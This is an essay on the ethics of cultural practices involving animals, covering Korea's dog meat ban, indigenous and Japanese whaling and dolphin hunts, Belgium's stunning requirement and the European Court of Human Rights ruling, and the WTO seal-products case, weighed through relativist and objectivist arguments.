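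South Korea's ban on dog meat protects dogs, but some of the demand has moved to goats, which can also suffer. At Moran Market near Seoul, the substitute is often black goat stew. A Korean who supports the ban because dogs feel pain should also worry about the goats. One who supports it because dogs have become members of the family has a reason to treat the two animals differently, but that reason concerns people's relationships with dogs and doesn't make a goat's pain any less bad.

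### Whaling and the appeal to need

Davies (2014), in *On the Supposed Importance of Cultural Traditions for Whaling Practice*, argues that tradition never justifies a killing that would otherwise be wrong. If people may kill cows for food, they may also kill whales of a species that isn't endangered. If people need whale meat to survive, their need justifies the hunt, even if the species is endangered. In both cases, tradition adds nothing to the justification. If the species is endangered and people could eat something else, Davies thinks pushing it towards extinction is worse than interrupting a tradition.

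Whether people need to kill animals can depend on tradition. An Arctic hunter who kills a seal because no crops grow nearby could perhaps move to a city. Davies suggests that a people's traditional ties to a place may entitle them to stay there. If so, they need to hunt, and that need would justify killing the seal.

Readers of Davies's essay objected that whalers might value their tradition more than the survival of a species. Davies agreed that it would have been better to discuss the badness of killing individual whales. But if killing any whale requires a serious reason, hunting a common species is not automatically acceptable, and keeping a tradition alive might be one such reason, a possibility the argument leaves out.

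The Makah, a Native American people in Washington State, stopped whaling in the 1920s after commercial fleets had depleted the grey whales. They legally killed one in 1999, and in June 2024 US regulators granted a waiver that would let them hunt up to 25 over ten years, subject to further permits. The Makah don't need the meat to survive, but they want to restore a practice that is central to their culture and that an 1855 treaty promised to protect. An objectivist can take these reasons seriously and still ask whether they outweigh a whale's life.

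Lynning Harfeld (2021), in *The Ethics of Whaling*, examines two defences of indigenous hunts. The Greenlandic politician Finn Lynge claimed that respect for the prey is inherent in genuine hunting cultures. Harfeld rejects this as unsupported and racist, because it credits people with virtue on the basis of their ethnicity. Harfeld gives more weight to indigenous rights, since past oppression is a reason to pay them special attention. But these rights are not absolute, as the United Nations' opposition to female genital mutilation shows. That comparison establishes that a tradition can't override every other claim, but not how strong a whale's claim is, so people who think whales have only weak claims could accept it and continue hunting.

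The dolphin hunt at Taiji, a Japanese town of about 3,500 people, is harder to defend as necessary. *Taiji and Dolphins* (Oberg, 2016) describes how fishermen drive whole pods into a cove with boats, close it with a net, sell some of the dolphins to aquariums and kill others. In the 2011–12 season they killed 899 and took 247 alive. In 2015, Japan's association of zoos and aquariums voted to stop getting dolphins from the hunt after the world association threatened to expel it, but the hunt continued. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

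The prefectural government defends the hunt by citing the town's economy and about 400 years of history, and adds that cows and pigs have feelings too. Oberg replies that other towns have had to replace an industry, that driving pods with motorboats is not an ancient custom, and that people should stop eating cows and pigs as well. He thinks the prefecture's best argument is a relativist one, that nobody has the right to tell the people of Taiji to give up their way of life. He objects that nearly everyone would tell a terrorist or a heroin dealer to give up theirs.

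These examples refute the claim that we may never judge a way of life, but they don't show that hunting dolphins resembles terrorism, and a resident of Taiji would deny that it does. Oberg also argues that the hunters expect the public to disapprove, since they hide the killing behind curtains. But slaughterhouses in countries that condemn Taiji usually keep their killing out of public view too.

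Garner argues in *Animal Welfare, Ethics and the Work of the International Whaling Commission* (2011) that it is inconsistent for the commission to treat whales only as stocks to conserve when its members accept duties to other animals. This argument avoids the question of moral truth. Japan, Norway and Iceland all belong to the World Organisation for Animal Health, which has adopted standards for humane slaughter. Yet by the Japanese government's own figures, up to 60 per cent of the minke whales killed in its research hunts did not die at once. A whaler could fairly reply to critics who allow deer hunting that shot deer don't always die at once either, but this doesn't explain why a whale's suffering should be ignored.

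### Slaughter without stunning

Flanders and Wallonia, two of Belgium's three regions, require slaughterers to stun animals unconscious before cutting their throats. For ritual slaughter, both allow reversible stunning, from which the animal would recover if it were not killed. Many Muslims accept this, but most Jewish authorities do not. Brussels, the third region, voted against a similar requirement in 2022.

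Muslim and Jewish organisations and individuals challenged the bans, first in Belgium. *Prohibition of religious slaughter in Executief van de Moslims van België* (2024) recounts that the Belgian Constitutional Court consulted the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2020 that European Union law did not prohibit them. The applicants then went to the European Court of Human Rights. Verniers (2024), in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, explains that in February 2024 this court found no violation of religious freedom and no discrimination. The judgment became final that June.

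The stunning rule applies to secular slaughterhouses too, so it doesn't forbid in worship what it permits in ordinary slaughter, which was Locke's concern. However, hunters and anglers in Belgium may still kill animals without stunning them. The applicants in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024) thought this unfair, but the European Court of Human Rights held that their situation was not relevantly similar to that of hunters and anglers. In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union had reasoned that requiring people to stun animals first would make hunting and recreational fishing meaningless. Observant Jews could say much the same about kosher slaughter, and their religion matters more to most of them than fishing does to most anglers.

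The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter doesn't force anyone to violate a religious duty, because people can give up meat. This is a good answer to the claim that the law makes religious observance impossible, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it is unfair, since other Belgians don't have to choose between their religion and local meat. PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules ban on the religious slaughter* (2024) says that Jews and Muslims will now have to buy meat from abroad. If they do, some animals will still be slaughtered without stunning, but in another country.

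### Public morals in law

The European Convention on Human Rights lets states limit religious freedom to protect "public morals", among other things. According to Singer (2024), the applicants argued that this covers only human dignity in relations between individuals. But Cranmer (2024), in *Ritual slaughter again*, reports that the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found the bans a proportionate way to protect animal welfare as an aspect of public morals. The court's *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2024) adds that the authorities had stayed within their "margin of appreciation", the discretion that the court leaves to states.

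The judges had to decide whether concern for animals was part of the morals that Belgian society could protect, and whether the bans went too far in protecting it. A relativist, an expressivist and a realist could all accept the judgment, because the judges did not have to decide whether it is objectively wrong to kill a conscious sheep.

The World Trade Organization took a similar approach to seals. In 2009 the European Union banned most trade in seal products, largely because Europeans objected to the way hunters kill seals, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained. Trade rules permit measures "necessary to protect public morals", and earlier rulings had defined public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. Canada argued that Europe tolerated comparable suffering in its own slaughterhouses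 and deer hunts. In May 2014, the organisation's Appellate Body answered that members may set different levels of protection even for similar moral concerns.

The Appellate Body nevertheless criticised how the European Union applied the ban. In practice, the indigenous exception favoured the Inuit of Greenland over those of Canada, and the European Union had not explained how the exception fitted its concern for seals, which can suffer just as much in an Inuit hunt. The European Union amended the rules in 2015. Under trade law, Europeans could therefore protect seals more than pigs, but they had to treat Inuit communities even-handedly.

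A law that depends on public morals protects animals only as far as the public cares about them, and a majority that dislikes a minority can use the same clause against it. Yohan Benizri, president of a federation of Belgian Jewish organisations, objected that the court had for the first time let animal welfare as a matter of public morals "trump the rights of minorities". The requirement of proportionality gives minorities some protection. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the same court accepted that protecting morals was a legitimate aim, but ruled that Northern Ireland could not make gay sex a crime. To weigh proportionality, judges have to decide how much a minority's freedom matters, and they can't do that merely by reporting what most people believe.

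### The charge of cultural imperialism

Many critics of animal advocacy share Benizri's worry. They say campaigners pick on foreigners and minorities and call it compassion. Paula Casal's "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?" (2003) takes up the opposite worry and argues that respect for minority cultures doesn't justify exempting them from laws against cruelty. An exemption may spare a minority some hardship, but the animals suffer for it and gain nothing from the culture it preserves.

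In "Animal Rights, Multiculturalism, and the Left" (2014), Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson argue that people need not choose between animal rights and multiculturalism. They accept that campaigns for animals can express prejudice and single out minorities. But multiculturalism, as they understand it, aims at justice between groups and doesn't exempt any group's practices from criticism. An advocate who worries about bias can focus more on the majority's farms instead of giving up advocacy for animals.

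Claire Jean Kim's *Dangerous Crossings* (2015) examines the Makah whale hunt and a dispute over the sale of live animals in San Francisco's Chinatown. Kim argues that each side tends to see one injustice and ignore the other. In Chinatown, activists saw the suffering of turtles and frogs but paid little attention to a long history of hostility to Chinese immigrants, while the merchants' defenders saw racism but said little about the animals. Kim asks both sides to look at the dispute from more than one perspective. Her approach rules out some bad reasons for closing the markets or keeping them open, but it doesn't settle whether a city council should close them.

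The most common form of the charge is that people who eat factory-farmed pork should not condemn dog meat. These critics are often inconsistent, but they can still be right about dog meat, just as a thief can be right that burglary is wrong. The charge doesn't apply to vegans, or to Koreans who campaign for pigs as well as dogs. But it does give critics who eat pork good reason to look at the farms that supply them before they campaign against other people's farms.

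Some arguments in these disputes require only consistency, while others need a moral principle that holds whether or not the other side accepts it.

| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Korean law protects dogs as companions, so it shouldn't let people farm them for meat | Consistency with Korean standards |
| Whaling countries should count whales' suffering because they count that of livestock | Consistency with standards they have accepted |
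| A critic who buys factory-farmed pork shouldn't condemn dog meat | Consistency within the critic's own views |
| Belgium shouldn't restrict ritual slaughter while it permits angling | Consistency, plus a principle of fairness between groups |
| Outsiders shouldn't impose their values, whatever their own code says | A principle that binds outsiders who reject it |
| Dolphin hunting would be wrong even if everyone in Taiji consistently approved of it | A truth about dolphins that doesn't depend on local approval |

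A relativist can use any of the first three. She can also condemn the dolphin hunt by her own standards, but she can't claim that the hunters are mistaken by any standard that binds them. She faces the same limit when she judges an empire whose code approves of forcing its values on others. People who think imperialism is wrong whatever the empire believes are relying on an objective principle, so they can't dismiss a claim about dolphins merely because it is objective too.

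South Korea could treat dogs and goats consistently either by protecting goats too or by letting people eat dogs again. As the debate over bull-baiting showed, consistency alone doesn't settle which to choose. Someone who thinks the country should protect goats needs a further reason, such as the claim that a goat's suffering matters. Many Koreans already accept that claim, so she may be able to persuade them without settling whether it is objectively true.
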